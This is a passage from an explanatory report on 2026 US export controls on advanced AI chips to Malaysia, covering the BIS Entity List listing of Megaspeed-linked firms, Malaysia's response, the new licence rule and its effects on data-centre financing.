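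BIS said it listed the companies because there was a "significant risk" that they were helping, or would help, to divert advanced computing goods. It didn't state that any of them had diverted a chip. An interdepartmental US committee can list a company on the basis of risk, without a trial or advance notice, so the listing is evidence of what American officials suspect but adds little proof. Alibaba, which Reuters identified as Apex's parent, said its subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

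Anyone sending a listed company an item covered by American export rules now needs a licence, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. The requirement covers far more than AI chips. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing will probably most affect resellers, server makers and suppliers of spare parts and software. Megaspeed can keep its servers, but it will find them harder to repair or replace.

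Malaysia reacted within a day. MITI said on 24 November that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the government's investment promotion agency, would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*. In one respect this went further than American law, since the Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, which doesn't normally include renting out floor space. A landlord still has reason to be careful, because American rules also prohibit storing or servicing an item that one knows was exported illegally.

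The same day, DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre operator that hopes to list its shares in the United States, began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts of capacity from it. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) relays this from a Bloomberg story. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 18 megawatts is enough to power about 12,000 Nvidia H100s, or 15 times the number that customs probably seized at the airport in June and October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources didn't say how much of the capacity Speedmatrix was using.

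If DayOne ends the lease, Speedmatrix will have to move its servers to another data centre, store them or sell them. Malaysia's permit rule would apply if the servers were sent abroad. A tenant that has lost its premises and can't easily get spare parts has an obvious reason to sell, so MITI would do well to check what is in the building before the servers leave.

On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about who buys its chips, saying Malaysia needed this to enforce its own regulations. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that he told local companies that "backdoor" deals were unacceptable and that they should avoid the seven listed companies. His request was reasonable, because Nvidia and its resellers know who first bought each server and Malaysia requires no import permit. But Malaysia could collect much of this information itself by requiring importers to register.

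### The new licence requirement for Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November rule on 15 November, two days after a report that Malaysian officials were bracing for it. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule limits large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies, and now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its summary describes these as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

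Because of the exemption for American-owned companies, identical orders can face different requirements. Suppose Oracle and a Malaysian cloud company each order 1,000 B200s for neighbouring buildings in Johor. Oracle's supplier has to report the shipment, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to get a licence first, even if both companies will use the chips the same way and neither has Chinese customers.

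In one way, the new rule is stricter for Malaysian buyers than the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed. The new rule's summary includes nothing like the old yearly allowance for each buyer, though it also sets no national limit.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS does not appear to have carried out any of these threats against Malaysia. It could still revise the rule after the comment period, and Congress is considering its own bills on remote access.

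### What has this cost Malaysian projects?

Most of the reported damage began before the rule existed. Banking executives told Teoh, for a story published on 13 November, that about half the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for Washington to clarify its position. One said that "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute", and that nobody would lend to a company under American investigation.

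The sums at risk are large. Companies won approval for RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of all approved investment in Malaysia. But nobody has published the value of the stalled deals, which the bankers did not describe as cancelled. The rule may have allowed some of the deals to go ahead by making clear that American-owned companies could still receive chips, while making others harder to finance.

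Investors also sold shares in YTL Power, whose parent, YTL, is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia. The company lost RM5.5 billion, about an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. The drop reflects their fear rather than lost revenue, and share prices can recover.

The only figure for the period since the rule took effect covers a wider area than Malaysia. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which doesn't give Malaysia's share. Some of that business presumably came from Chinese customers renting restricted chips, which Washington wanted to stop, but a Malaysian data centre left with unused space loses the income either way.

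More costs may come in the next few months. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive without the new licence until 21 December 2026 if they meet the rule's conditions. Data centres with Chinese customers above the rental threshold must get a licence or cut those customers off by the February deadline.

### Does Washington think the permit rule is enough?

American officials apparently did not trust Malaysia to stop chips at the border. BIS called Malaysia a higher-than-normal risk 16 months after Malaysia's permit rule took effect, and the summary of its own rule doesn't mention the Malaysian one. If officials had trusted Malaysia's border controls, they would have had less reason to check each buyer before the chips were sent.

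Still, the new requirement reflects more than Malaysia's enforcement record. Singapore is on the same list, although its prosecutors have brought the largest set of chip fraud cases in the region. The exemption for American companies also suggests that BIS cares most about who controls the chips. Malaysia's permit rule was never designed to establish that, and even perfect enforcement at Kuala Lumpur airport wouldn't have shown US officials who was using the servers in Johor.

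American officials might also want more than a permit rule because of the scale of the suspected smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H100s, which is above Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 but within its range. The total isn't specific to Malaysia, and AIAIAI.FYI's summary doesn't include the firm's method.

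In practice, the American requirement fills a gap in the Malaysian one. Until November, a smuggler could generally get a server as far as Malaysia without an American licence. Now an exporter who names Malaysia as the destination faces questions before the server ships, unless the buyer is American-owned. The licence applications and reports should also give BIS a much better record of who imports chips into Malaysia than the Malaysian government has. This helps explain why Johari asked Washington for a list of importers on 1 December.

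Malaysia has cooperated without accepting that American controls bind it. MITI said in its 13 November statement that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and that companies in Malaysia should take foreign restrictions into account even though the government doesn't enforce them. The ministry was considering further measures to strengthen its controls, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026), but hadn't announced any by early December.

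The distinction is smaller than MITI suggests. A company applying for a Malaysian chip permit normally has to attach a US re-export licence, and the government told data centres to avoid the seven blacklisted companies within a day of the US notice. In both cases Malaysia left the main decision to the US government, though it kept the right to decide for itself.
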